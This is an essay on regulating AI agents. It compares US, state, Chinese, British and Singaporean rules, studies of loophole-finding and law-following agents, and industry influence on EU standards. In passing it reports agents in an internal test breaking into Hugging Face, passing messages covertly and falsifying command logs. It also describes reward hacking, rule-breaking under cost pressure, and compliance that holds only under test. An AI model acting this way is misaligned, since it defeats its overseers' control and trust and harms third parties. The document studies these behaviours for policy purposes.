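The FRONTIER Act has changed considerably since July. The original bipartisan bill, H.R. 9925, set duties according to the developer's size, including risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It would also have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reporting and risk disclosure, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supported the bill. After the Hugging Face break-in, Representative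 Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containment (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

Representative Lori Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, but it has lost the support of Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the original with her. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) call her version the least prescriptive of the three December proposals. They describe Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act as a full licensing system that would in effect write the administration's current practice into law. Schiff introduced it on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service.

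The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Its government evaluators would test a model before the developer used it internally as well as before release. A licence that applies only at release, as Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act's, would not have covered the research model in the Hugging Face attack. The draft SAFE AI Act would also let the government require "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and a specified level of human oversight. Given enough skilled staff, government evaluators inside OpenAI might have asked why agents with no approved way to communicate were passing messages through a package service.

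The draft has one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" that leaves states free to go further. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other rules would not apply for 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, developers would not have to meet its safety standards until about July 2028.

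All four proposals concentrate on developers. As their sponsors and Hashim and colleagues describe them, none would require the company that buys an agent to cap its payments or limit its access to files.

### California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois have acted without waiting for Congress, enacting laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2025), writing while the newer bills were still under debate, explained that state legislators chose transparency partly because SB 1047, an earlier California bill with more emphasis on liability, had caused so much controversy.

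Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer manages catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model it uses internally will get around human oversight. The law therefore covers a developer's internal use of its models, which many product rules do not. But it lets the developer choose the measures. A developer that fails to isolate a test from the internet does not breach its framework if the framework never included that measure.

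The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. If the safeguard in the earlier example costs $3 million a year, a developer that had promised it could leave it out, pay the maximum penalty for one violation and still save $2 million. Bad publicity or penalties for several violations would reduce or erase that saving. The developer could also avoid the penalty at no cost by writing a more modest framework that doesn't promise the safeguard.

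SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. It is again unclear whether the Hugging Face break-in qualifies. As the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains, the state definitions generally require actual harm, such as death or injury, but they also cover a model that deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, but some of the agents falsified records of their commands, which looks like deception. OpenAI could answer that SB 53 counts deception only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. That higher risk would be hard to establish within 15 days.

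New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, will require reports within 72 hours. The state will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Developers will probably adopt one set of procedures for all these laws. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

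### China: detailed policy, with the binding rules elsewhere

On 8 May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national planning commission and the industry ministry issued Implementation Opinions on intelligent agents. According to *The month in 5 bytes* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Hogan Lovells, the Opinions divide decisions into those only the user may make, those the agent may make with the user's authorisation, and those the agent may make by itself. Users have a right to know about the agent's autonomous decisions and keep ultimate control over them.

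A purchasing company could easily apply this scheme. Only an employee could choose a new bank, while the agent could sign a year's contract with an employee's approval and reorder paper without asking. Irreversible actions would either be reserved for employees or need their approval. Sorting an agent's work this way is better than sorting it by the model the agent uses, because the stakes depend on the decision.

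The Opinions also call for access control, attack detection, protection of personal information and controls on agents' behaviour. They would impose strict regulation on high-risk sectors and leave lower-risk ones to industry self-regulation. Hogan Lovells calls some of these provisions requirements but says the Opinions do not have the force of law. They set policy for officials and technical standards for industry, and a company does not break the law merely by departing from them.

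Chinese companies have binding duties under older laws. Rules from 2023 govern companies that offer generative AI services to the public in China, and some of them must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. The Personal Information Protection Law gives people rights over important automated decisions, and serious violations can bring fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of the previous year's turnover. The Cyberspace Administration has a leading role in enforcing both.

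That may give the Opinions more influence than their legal status alone would, because a company that wants to register a new service has good reason to follow the advice of the agency that registers it. But the 2023 rules exempt research and development that companies do not offer to the Chinese public, so they would not cover an internal test like OpenAI's. Other laws on data and computer security could still apply.

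### The United Kingdom: old consumer law for new sellers

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has taken a very different approach. Its research paper of 9 March 2026 starts from existing consumer law, which applies whether a person or an AI agent deals with the customer. The law firm Reed Smith summarises the accompanying guidance for businesses. They should:

- tell customers they are dealing with an agent if that might affect a purchase, and not exaggerate what it can do;
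- design the agent to respect consumers' legal rights;
- have people regularly review its prices, marketing, refunds and handling of complaints;
- correct it quickly when it goes wrong.

Suppose a shop's agent tells customers that they cannot return a faulty kettle after 14 days. British law generally gives them 30 days to reject faulty goods. If the agent wrongly refuses 10,000 refunds of £30, the shop keeps £300,000, and few customers will sue over £30. The Competition and Markets Authority can act without waiting for customers to sue. It can decide for itself that the shop broke the law and fine the shop up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, which is £20 million if the turnover is £200 million.

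The guidance is not itself binding, but it is based on law that the shop must follow. The CMA does not have to show that anyone at the shop meant to mislead customers, whereas the American hacking statute is hard to apply when no human had criminal intent. The shop remains responsible even if it buys its agent from a supplier, so it must find one whose agent states refund rights correctly or check the agent's answers itself. Reed Smith therefore expects businesses to build consumer protection into agents from the start.

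But consumer law covers only part of the problem. It would not help the supplier whose quote the purchasing agent leaked, because the supplier is a business, and it has little to do with a break-in during a developer's test. The CMA also worries about "agentic collusion", in which several companies' pricing agents learn to keep prices high. Consumer law fits this poorly too, and competition law usually depends on an agreement or some contact between the companies, which may not exist.

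The CMA and the regulators for finance, data protection and communications published a joint paper on agents on 31 March. They agree that existing British regulatory frameworks cover most AI agents. The paper places agents on a five-level scale of autonomy, where the lowest level is a tool that only reacts and the highest is an actor that needs little human input. The scale could help the four regulators describe products consistently, but a higher level does not always mean more risk, since a highly autonomous agent that sorts photographs is less worrying than a simple one that moves money.

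### Singapore: voluntary engineering advice

Singapore's framework for agents gives much more practical detail than Britain's guidance but has no penalties. IMDA and two other government agencies updated it on 20 May 2026 with input from more than 60 organisations. Under the framework, organisations should limit an agent's tools and data according to the risk, make particular people accountable, test the agent before use and monitor it afterwards, and tell users what it can do and whom to contact when it fails.

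IMDA advises removing a tool instead of telling the agent not to use it. This would improve almost any deployment, and an engineer can act on it the same day. Lawyers could spend months on SB 53 without it leading anyone to change an agent's permissions. IMDA can also revise its advice after a few months of experience, as it did in May, while the EU needed new legislation to change a deadline.

Organisations check their own compliance with the framework and face no penalty for ignoring it. A deployer could agree with all of IMDA's advice and still adopt only the measures that protect itself.

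Voluntary advice can also have legal effects outside negligence cases. If a bank's contracts require suppliers to follow the framework, a supplier that does not is in breach. Singapore's existing laws on personal data and computer misuse apply whether or not a company follows the framework.

### Comparing the results

| Rules | Technical measures named | Compulsory? | Who checks? | After a breach |
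|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal accord | Audits and internal controls | No | Auditors hired by the companies | No set penalty |
| California's SB 53 | The developer's own choice | Yes: publish and follow a framework, report incidents | Attorney General | Up to $1m per violation |
| China's Opinions | Access control, attack detection, limits on autonomous decisions | No | Cyberspace Administration, under older laws | Fines under older laws |
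| UK consumer law and CMA guidance | Human review; design that respects consumer rights | The law is, the guidance is not | CMA | Up to 10 per cent of turnover |
| Singapore's framework | Limits on tools and data, testing, monitoring | No | The organisation itself | None under the framework |

The most detailed engineering advice is voluntary, and the binding rules contain little engineering detail. A legislature could require two measures without mandating a particular product: least privilege, and access to a person who can stop the agent. Detailed rules can become outdated quickly, but these two measures are unlikely to.

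*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes signs of a consensus on frontier models, with lawmakers in several places asking developers to implement and publish safety frameworks. Agreement makes compliance cheaper for companies that sell in many markets. But it is weak evidence that the frameworks reduce harm, because legislators copy one another and developers began writing such frameworks before any law required them.

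Nobody has good evidence yet on which approach leads to fewer accidents. SB 53 had been in force for six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so it did not prevent that attack. It may have prevented others by making some developer examine its internal tests more closely, but there would be no public record of that.

Counting incidents would not settle the matter either. If companies reported 40 incidents in a country with a reporting law and four in a country without one, the first country might have worse agents, more agents or better records. A useful comparison would require knowing how many agents were in use in each country and what they were allowed to do, and a similar effort to find failures in both. Even then, the comparison could miss part of a law's effect, because developers usually sell the same model in many countries and a safeguard that one government requires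 may protect people in all of them.

Differences between deployers may be easier to study. Singapore could ask a group of companies to adopt IMDA's controls at different times, in random order, and compare how often their agents made unauthorised payments or leaked files before and after. The companies would need to keep the same kind of logs throughout. Otherwise, the controls might reveal failures that had previously gone unrecorded and appear to have caused them.

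## What can law not achieve?

Better evidence would help governments choose between these approaches, but some difficulties affect all of them. Laws take years to write, and lawmakers have to describe a technology that keeps changing. Once a law is in force, somebody has to prove a breach and find the person responsible, and by then the damage may be permanent. These difficulties are old, and lawyers have partial remedies for each.

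### Slow laws and fast agents

The AI Act's rules for a hiring agent will take effect more than six years after the European Commission proposed them, whereas agents went from reserving the wrong library book to breaking into a major AI platform in about two years.

Courts are slow because they handle one dispute at a time, after the event. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that court processes cannot keep up with agents that act at machine speed, often across several organisations. If a purchasing agent signs 200 bad contracts overnight, a court may take a year to rule on the first one.

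But old laws can still apply to new technology. The duty to take reasonable care is not limited to particular technologies, so it applied to agents as soon as companies began to use them. Governments can also act quickly when officials already have broad powers, as the US administration did when it applied export controls to Anthropic's models. However, when officials have so much discretion, companies cannot easily predict what they will do.

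### Definitions that miss the risk

In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) compare eleven regulatory frameworks with the technical documents of six AI developers. They conclude that legal definitions tend to miss the engineering choices that make an agent risky, namely its instructions, permissions and sandbox, and the program that runs its loop.

The G7's principles concentrate on the most advanced models, but a smaller, older model with access to a company's bank account can empty it, which an advanced model that only writes text cannot do. The European Data Protection Supervisor reserves the term "agentic AI" for a system that coordinates several agents, which would exclude a purchasing agent that works alone.

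Osmond and Jego are right about permissions, but they go too far when they argue that an agent's steps are inherently unforeseeable to its developer because the agent works them out as it goes. Courts usually ask whether a company could foresee the kind of harm, not the exact way it came about. As Blycha and colleagues point out, published incidents already give deployers reason to expect that agents can exceed their instructions and take irreversible actions. Any company could have predicted that an agent might place an unwanted order, even if nobody could have predicted that the order would be for live fish.

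A legal definition also shows companies how to avoid being covered. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, use the word "avoision" for conduct that obeys a law's wording but defeats its purpose. One of their examples is Japan, which killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research in international whaling rules. They suggest that a company might try to escape the AI Act by having a person nominally make the final decision, so that its system no longer looks autonomous. For example, the purchasing company could pay someone to click "approve" 400 times a day.

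This trick might well fail, because the Act's definition expressly includes systems that only make recommendations. There is still an incentive to try it, because compliance can cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, according to estimates cited by Yew and colleagues.

Lawmakers can reduce the problem by regulating software according to what it can do instead of what type it is. For example, a rule could require anyone who lets software make payments to be able to stop those payments. It would apply to agents, simple scripts and future kinds of software. It would also burden some harmless software, so lawmakers would have to keep that burden small.

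### Proving what happened

A victim who has found the right agent still has to prove who was responsible for it and what went wrong. According to Blycha and colleagues, current technical protocols can confirm that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but not which person is legally responsible for it or whether that person validly gave it authority.

Blycha and colleagues propose a register that ties every agent to an identified person or company. Each entry would include legal terms that software could check before the agent acts, and businesses could refuse to deal with unregistered agents. If an agent sent a false accusation to a supplier's customer, the customer could look up whose agent it was. But the register would not establish whether the developer or the deployer was careless, or whether a better safeguard would have stopped the message. The design still needs testing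 in practice, and it offers less protection against people who do not register their agents.

Courts can make up for some missing evidence with presumptions like those in the EU's new Product Liability Directive. These help victims but sometimes make an innocent company pay.

### Operators out of reach

A criminal in another country will not register an agent. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical agent that a criminal gang uses to blackmail a teenager out of $90,000 in cryptocurrency. The agent works under a false name, finds its victim through an online investors' group and sends the money through a service that hides its origin. Unlike a human accomplice, it would not betray the gang in exchange for a shorter sentence, and the gang could erase its memory.

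Police have chased anonymous foreign fraudsters for decades, often most successfully by working through businesses within their reach, such as banks and web hosts. Agents also depend on computing power, and O'Keefe and colleagues point out that AI chips are easier to control than software because few companies make them and large data centres hold most of them. They suggest chips that would not run uncertified agents.

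Legal controls on data centres would not stop somebody from running a small model on an ordinary computer. Data centres may also become a less reliable point of control. Blycha and colleagues cite an October 2026 Anthropic article reporting that AI models may be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre.

### Harm that money cannot undo

A court can award damages to a supplier whose reputation an agent has ruined, but it cannot bring back the customers. It also cannot make a leaked secret confidential again or revive someone who has died.

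The threat of a penalty can still prevent such harm if it makes a company careful beforehand. As the $500 million example showed, this works only if the company can pay and expects a victim to sue. For irreversible harm, the law has to apply earlier, through required safeguards, inspections or a court order that stops a dangerous activity. That requires skilled staff, whom the EU's AI Office is still hiring, and a law that specifies in advance what companies must do.

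### Precise rules and open-ended duties

Suppose a law requires a person's approval for any payment above $1,000. The rule is easy to understand, software can enforce it, and an inspector can check the records in minutes. But an agent that wants a $2,700 copier can avoid the rule by asking the supplier for three $900 invoices.

Lawmakers could respond by counting related payments within 30 days as a single payment. The agent could then lease the copier for $90 a month. Each amendment makes the law longer and restricts some innocent purchases, such as weekly coffee deliveries.

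The alternative is to give the company an open-ended duty to supervise its agent reasonably. Splitting the invoice does not get around this duty, because a judge can ask whether anybody was really supervising. But the company does not know what the duty requires in practice. A person could read every order, one in twenty, or only those that software flags as unusual, and the company may not learn which of these was enough until somebody sues. Until then, it may waste money on needless checks out of caution, or carelessly assume that it is already doing enough.

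*Rules versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares precise rules with open-ended duties, which Kaplow calls "standards". In his account, the main difference is that lawmakers work out what a rule requires in advance, while courts work out what an open-ended duty requires after the event. A rule therefore takes more work to write but less to apply. It suits conduct that happens often and in similar ways, while an open-ended duty suits conduct that is rare or varied.

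Suppose a rule costs $500,000 to prepare and $100 each time somebody applies it, while an open-ended duty costs $50,000 to prepare and $1,000 to apply. The rule saves $900 per use, so it recovers its extra $450,000 in preparation costs after 500 uses. Companies make millions of payments, which favours a rule for payments. An agent that orders live fish is a much rarer problem, and a general duty of supervision covers it even if nobody foresaw it.

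Evasion makes the rule less worthwhile because lawmakers have to amend it. If they amend it ten times at $100,000 each, it must be used in about 1,600 cases to pay for itself. The rule would still be worth its cost for payments, but not for activities that lead to only a few hundred cases.

Lawmakers can combine precise rules with general duties. If the law sets a fixed limit on payments and a general duty to supervise, a company that splits its invoices to stay under the limit still breaks the duty. Tax law in many countries works this way, with thousands of precise rules and a general one that lets the authorities disregard arrangements designed to avoid tax.

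### An experiment in finding loopholes

Finding a good loophole used to require an expensive lawyer. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models find loopholes without being asked.

Liu and colleagues' concern comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens those that score well. Models often learn to raise the score without doing the intended job, which researchers call reward hacking. Liu's team reasoned that a law resembles a scoring system because it contains measurable thresholds and exceptions, but its wording captures only part of its purpose.

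The researchers built 72 simulated settings. Thirty-two used real rules, such as those on share trading by company insiders, drug patents and airline tickets, as they stood before anyone closed their known loopholes. Twenty more contained loopholes the researchers had planted, and the last twenty had the same planted loopholes in invented worlds.

The experiment ran in rounds:

1. A fairly small model, Qwen3-30B, read the rules and a description of how it would score points.
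2. It wrote several plans.
3. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, converted each plan into actions, simulated the results and calculated a score.
4. Training strengthened the plans that scored best.
5. Each successful exploit led to a new rule against it, called a patch, which Qwen had to obey in the next round.

In the airline setting, the traveller earned points for reaching a destination cheaply. Qwen proposed "hidden-city" tickets, where the traveller books a flight to somewhere further on and gets off at the stopover. It recommended hand luggage only, because a checked suitcase would go on to the ticketed destination. It also advised travellers not to link such bookings to their frequent-flyer accounts, which the airline could suspend.

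Across the 32 settings with real rules, the trained model rediscovered 61.25 per cent of the known loopholes. Without that training, the same model found 53.75 per cent when it wrote an equal number of plans. In the invented worlds, the untrained model found 60.6 per cent and the trained one 52.1 per cent. The model therefore already had most of the ability to find loopholes, and a company would not need to train one specially.

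Heavier penalties made little difference. Multiplying them by twenty delayed the first loophole but hardly changed how many the model found.

Liu and colleagues then continued the experiment for 100 rounds in five of the settings to see what happened as patches accumulated. The model kept finding loopholes, including 64 in the rules on drug patents. Many patches had banned one version of a trick but not the underlying mechanism, so the model's later plans often reused the trick with the wording changed to fit the new rules.

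The patches helped somewhat. The best scores came early in most settings, and by the last round no plan passed the check in four of the five settings. But by then the drug patent rules had gained 58 patches, which honest companies would also have to read.

### From the simulation to real law

The experiment is good evidence that a model can find gaps in a written rule just by trying to score well under it, but much weaker evidence that the plans would succeed in the real world. Language models worked out the consequences of each plan and also decided which plans matched known loopholes. Human reviewers agreed with 93 of 100 matching decisions, but the scoring still looks generous. The airline plan counted as a match for nine of ten historical fixes, partly because it told travellers to compare fuel surcharges.

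The model may also have reproduced some loopholes from its training data instead of discovering them, since the historical ones were all public knowledge. The invented worlds reduce this concern but do not remove it, because their loopholes follow patterns that researchers had already described.

More importantly, every loophole in the simulation stayed open until a patch closed it, whereas a real judge can decide that a clever plan already breaks the law, especially if the law includes an open-ended duty. Real companies also risk lawsuits and angry customers. The results therefore raise more concern about precise rules than about law as a whole. However, Qwen3-30B is far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so a company using one of those could probably exploit loopholes better.

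Lawmakers can use the same tools. Liu and colleagues suggest searching a draft law for loopholes before it takes effect and having human experts check the results. Yew and colleagues want lawmakers to adopt red teaming, a computer security practice in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. A model searching for ways around the $1,000 rule might find split invoices, leases and gift cards in an afternoon. The drafters could then close the first two loopholes and decide that the third did not justify a longer rule.

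Drafters have the advantage while they work in private, but companies gain it once they see the text. Companies know their own businesses, can use models that did not exist when the law passed, and need only one gap, which lawmakers may take a year to close. A duty to disclose new avoidance schemes would shorten that delay. In Britain, promoters must already report certain tax avoidance schemes to the tax authority.

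### Agents that obey the law

Lawmakers could require agents that do not try to evade laws, instead of making laws harder to evade. O'Keefe and colleagues propose that developers design agents to refuse to break the law, even when their users order it. They contrast these law-following agents with "AI henchmen", which serve their users loyally and obey the law only when doing so is advantageous.

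Suppose a manager tells an AI purchasing agent to log into a wholesaler's private database with a leaked password. An AI henchman would estimate the chance of getting caught, while a law-following agent would refuse and perhaps offer to ask the wholesaler for a quote.

Earlier proposals of this kind would have translated laws into computer code. O'Keefe and colleagues consider this unnecessary because language models can read statutes and court decisions, look up changes and consult a lawyer in hard cases. They want agents to obey only some laws, starting with the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and basic tort law, and would let agents take some risk where the law is unclear. OpenAI's published specification for its models already includes an instruction to comply with applicable laws.

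O'Keefe and colleagues suggest requiring agents to pass a test of their obedience to the law before anyone can deploy them in the most sensitive uses, especially in government. They also suggest letting people cancel bad contracts that an AI henchman has talked them into.

The proposal places legal duties on the agent itself. People and companies have both rights and duties, but the two need not go together. A young child, for example, has many rights and few duties. O'Keefe and colleagues would give agents duties but no rights, and so no legal personhood. They also respond to the objection that an agent is only a tool. They accept that we rightly blame the attacker for a stabbing and not the knife, but argue that if a knife could recognise a murder and retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

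Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, points to existing parallels, such as communities of property owners in Spain. Such a community is not a legal person, yet people can sue it and authorities can fine it in its own name. This suggests that the legal category is workable. But the property owners have money, while an agent has only what somebody gives it, the same difficulty that personhood raised. The agent's duty therefore matters mainly as a description of how it must behave. The people who build and deploy it still have to answer for it, as O'Keefe and colleagues intend.

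They support penalties for those people too, but think penalties alone are too weak for the most dangerous uses. Breaches are hard to detect, it is hard to prove what caused the harm, and some companies cannot pay. Governments are even harder to hold responsible, because the law often protects them from being sued. In one of their examples, a prison warden punishes a prisoner by withholding medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. American law lets the prisoner sue a human warden, but if an AI agent ran the prison and deceived the medical staff, there might be nobody to sue. Human officials can also refuse an illegal order, from conscience or fear of prison, and this protection would be lost in a government staffed by AI agents that obey illegal orders.

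### Would the obedience last?

An agent that obeys the law only when doing so costs little is not much use. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve models as a company's purchasing assistant. Each had to choose a supplier of toner cartridges. In one version, a state rule required environmentally certified suppliers for purchases above $1,000. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800.

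When the prompt stated the rule as a command without mentioning a fine, ten of the twelve models complied every time. When the researchers added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, compliance fell from 100 to 34 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash and from 100 to 48 per cent for Gemma 4, while five models still complied every time. Some models evidently treated the fine as a price, as parents did in a well-known study of day-care centres, where more of them arrived late after the centres began fining lateness. Pressure from managers and other employees also led to many violations.

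Overall compliance ranged from 43.5 per cent for the worst model to 89.5 per cent for the best. These figures probably overstate lawbreaking, because some prompts told the agent that certification was not mandatory. The twelve models also did not include the strongest now available. Still, a company that chooses its model by price could easily end up with one that breaks the law when a manager complains about the budget.

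Okamoto and colleagues also found that the model mentioned the rule in its stated reasoning in 96 per cent of more than 6,000 violations, so courts could usually tell from the logs that it had not simply overlooked the law.

Other agents break the law because they do not check whether what they are doing is legal. *Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) tested how agents choose pictures for websites, merchandise and presentations. Half the pictures were free to use and half were under copyright, and the agent could tell which only by reading the information attached to each file. With neutral instructions, agents chose copyrighted pictures about as often as people did. When the instructions said to respect copyright, agents were substantially more likely than people to choose copyrighted pictures.

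Hernandez Delgado is more worried about "performative compliance", in which an agent obeys the law during tests but not when it is unmonitored. Some results are encouraging. In one study, most of the eight models tested refused more than 90 per cent of requests for help in breaking the laws of war. But those requests were blatant, and the purchasing agent's opportunities to break the law are subtler. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which is a known weakness of certification.

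Even a perfectly obedient agent would have to choose between following a law's wording and following its purpose. An agent that followed only the wording would look for loopholes, as the model in the simulation did. To follow the purpose, it would have to judge what lawmakers were trying to achieve, and Hernandez Delgado argues that this brings back the disagreements about values that obedience to law was meant to avoid. That is partly true, but judges interpret the purpose of laws every day, and the text and earlier decisions leave them much less freedom than an open moral question would. O'Keefe and colleagues list loopholes among the problems they have not solved.

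### Conflicting, unjust and unsuitable laws

Laws also conflict. One country's court may order a company to hand over a supplier's records while another country's privacy law forbids it. An agent that has to obey both can only stop and ask a person. This is fine for an occasional dispute, but not if it happens with every foreign order.

Some laws deserve to be broken. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that an autocratic government could use law-following agents to prevent resistance and report dissidents. Kolt (2026) warns in *Superintelligence and Law* that agents could also make perfect enforcement possible, with a penalty for every minor offence. That would leave no room for civil disobedience, and people might face punishment before they could challenge a bad law in court. A democracy could reduce the danger by requiring agents only to refuse serious crimes rather than to report their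 users, but an autocrat would choose different requirements.

Kolt also doubts that laws written for people will suit agents that are far more capable. Such agents might break the law in ways no human could detect, or cause harm without breaking it. For example, if a million purchasing agents each ordered a few extra boxes of paper because of a rumoured shortage, they would empty the shops, though every order would be legal. However, the law has long dealt with corporations and governments, which are also more powerful than any individual, although Kolt calls its record with them mixed.

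Agents may help to write the laws they must obey. A Brazilian city used AI to draft legislation in 2023, and several Claude models contributed to the document on how Claude should behave. Legislators can keep the final vote, but that is a weak safeguard if they do not understand the draft.

### Law that depends on engineering

A statute can require AI agents to obey the law, but it cannot ensure that training produces agents that do. The law-following proposal therefore depends on engineers coming close to guaranteeing how a model will behave. Lawmakers need to regulate agents partly because engineers cannot guarantee this.

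This would be fatal if law-following agents were meant to replace other safeguards, but it is much less damaging if they supplement them. Hernandez Delgado observes that legal systems do not assume citizens always obey, and that they prepare for breaches. Suppose purchasing agents have a million chances a year to profit by breaking the law, and training reduces the share they take from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. That still leaves 10,000 breaches, but courts and inspectors have 90,000 fewer to deal with. Spending caps and the deployer's liability apply whether or not the training succeeds. One important difference from citizens is that a flaw in a shared model can affect many agents at once, a problem that also worries insurers.

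The dependence on engineering is most serious in government, where O'Keefe and colleagues most want law-following agents. Their reason is that penalties on the state are weak, but this also leaves little other protection if an agent passes its test and later breaks the law. A government that puts agents in charge of prisoners should therefore have safeguards beyond a certificate. It should require a named official to approve any order that could do permanent harm, and it should let victims sue the state for what its agents do.

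## Who shapes the rules, and can industry capture them?

Lawmakers need engineers to tell them which safeguards work, and many of the engineers who know AI agents best work for the companies that the rules would bind. Those companies help write the EU's technical standards, had a leading role in its Code of Practice, and design many of the tests that regulators hear about. Their involvement can make the rules better informed, but it can also weaken them or make compliance expensive enough to keep out competitors.

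### What counts as capture

Regulatory capture means steering rules or regulators towards the interests of the industry they govern and away from the public's. The economist George Stigler wrote in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for [their] benefit". Dickinson, who cites Stigler, explains that the public tends to lose because a new rule may matter a great deal to each of a few companies but very little to any one voter. The companies therefore hire lobbyists, while the voters do not notice the rule.

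Lobbying is not in itself capture. Companies tell regulators what a rule would cost, and so do trade unions and charities. Regulators have good reason to listen to companies, because even an agency with excellent engineers will not know how companies adjust their systems after release or how customers use them. But companies choose which parts of this knowledge to share.

A rule is captured only if it moved away from the public interest and industry influence caused the move.

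Industry captures a rule when it changes the rule in a way that leaves the public worse off. Suppose a draft standard requires a person to approve every payment an agent makes. It would be capture if developers' employees outvoted the rest of the committee to remove this check even though it was worth the burden. If a developer instead objects that staff would face hundreds of requests a day and approve them unread, and the committee limits the requirement to large payments and new accounts, industry has changed the rule but probably improved it. If the committee drops the requirement because a finance ministry wants more businesses to use agents, the public may be worse off, but industry did not cause the change.

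Capture is harder to identify in real cases because people disagree about the public interest, and nobody can observe what a rule would have been without the lobbying. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites the scholar Daniel Carpenter's warning that a rule can match one group's preferences without that group having captured it. The most useful evidence is a series of drafts and a record of who asked for each change and who had a chance to object.

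### Who writes Europe's AI standards?

The AI Act requires "appropriate" accuracy from an agent that sorts job applications. Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write the standards that define such terms in technical detail, through a joint committee, JTC 21. Once the European Commission has approved a standard and cited it in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it are presumed to comply, so the committee's members have some of a legislator's power.

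CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of those members. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, tried to reconstruct one for *Bias baked in*. It searched LinkedIn and other public pages for people who mentioned working on JTC 21 or whom others described as members, and found 143.

| Whom the member represents | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
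| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together made up 55 per cent of the members the search found. But the Commission put the membership at more than 200, so the search missed at least 57 people. If the committee had exactly 200 members, the corporate and consultancy share could be anywhere from 39 to 68 per cent, depending on who the missing people were.

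In January 2025, the European Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry experts were still the majority. It has since cited a questionnaire, launched that March, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The difference could come from who answered the questionnaire, or from consultants who described themselves as independent. Outsiders cannot easily check, because the results are on a platform that requires a login.

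Counting participants is a poor way to measure influence, because national delegations cast the formal votes and a multinational with offices in several countries can join several of the national bodies behind them. One anonymous expert recalled hearing very similar opinions from people from seven countries, then learning that they "have the same line manager". Microsoft employees regularly led at least three delegations. They had to present the position their national committee had agreed, but they could influence the discussion that produced it. An officer on one national committee estimated that at most five people actually write the standards.

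The best evidence of industry trying to shape the content of the rules concerns ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. According to an expert who worked on both the European and international committees, large technology companies pushed for the EU to use it as its quality management standard. A Microsoft employee had edited it. But the standard covers risks to the organisation, while the AI Act is meant to protect people's health, safety and rights. The expert feared that using the standard would have let companies weigh human rights against profit. For example, a firm selling a hiring agent might have accepted some bias against applicants because correcting it would delay a profitable launch.

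That would have been a strong case of capture, but the attempt failed. The committee agreed to go through the standard line by line and depart from it where necessary, and the Commission ruled the standard unsuitable for the Act's quality management requirement. The dispute delayed that work by more than a year. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected companies of causing delays deliberately, which is plausible but unproven. Providers did benefit because the standards as a whole were late, which Gardhouse and colleagues identify as a key reason lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties.

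### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It wanted the public to know who employs the committee's experts, whom the consultants represent and what happens in meetings.

CEN and CENELEC replied that their rules keep working documents within the participating organisations, but that anyone may comment on a finished draft during a public enquiry. They also said they had done more than usual to publicise the AI work, including through a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. The enquiry is a real opportunity to object, but it comes after the experts have settled most of the text, and a small charity may struggle to reopen a choice that engineers made two years earlier.

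The Commission resisted applying the rules it uses for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Every AI provider has such a conflict, so the committee would lose much of its technical knowledge under those rules. This is a good reason to let company engineers take part, but their employers could still be disclosed. The Commission also argued that releasing preparatory documents would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. This may be true of draft standards, which the organisations hope to sell in finished form, but publishing a list of members would have little effect on sales.

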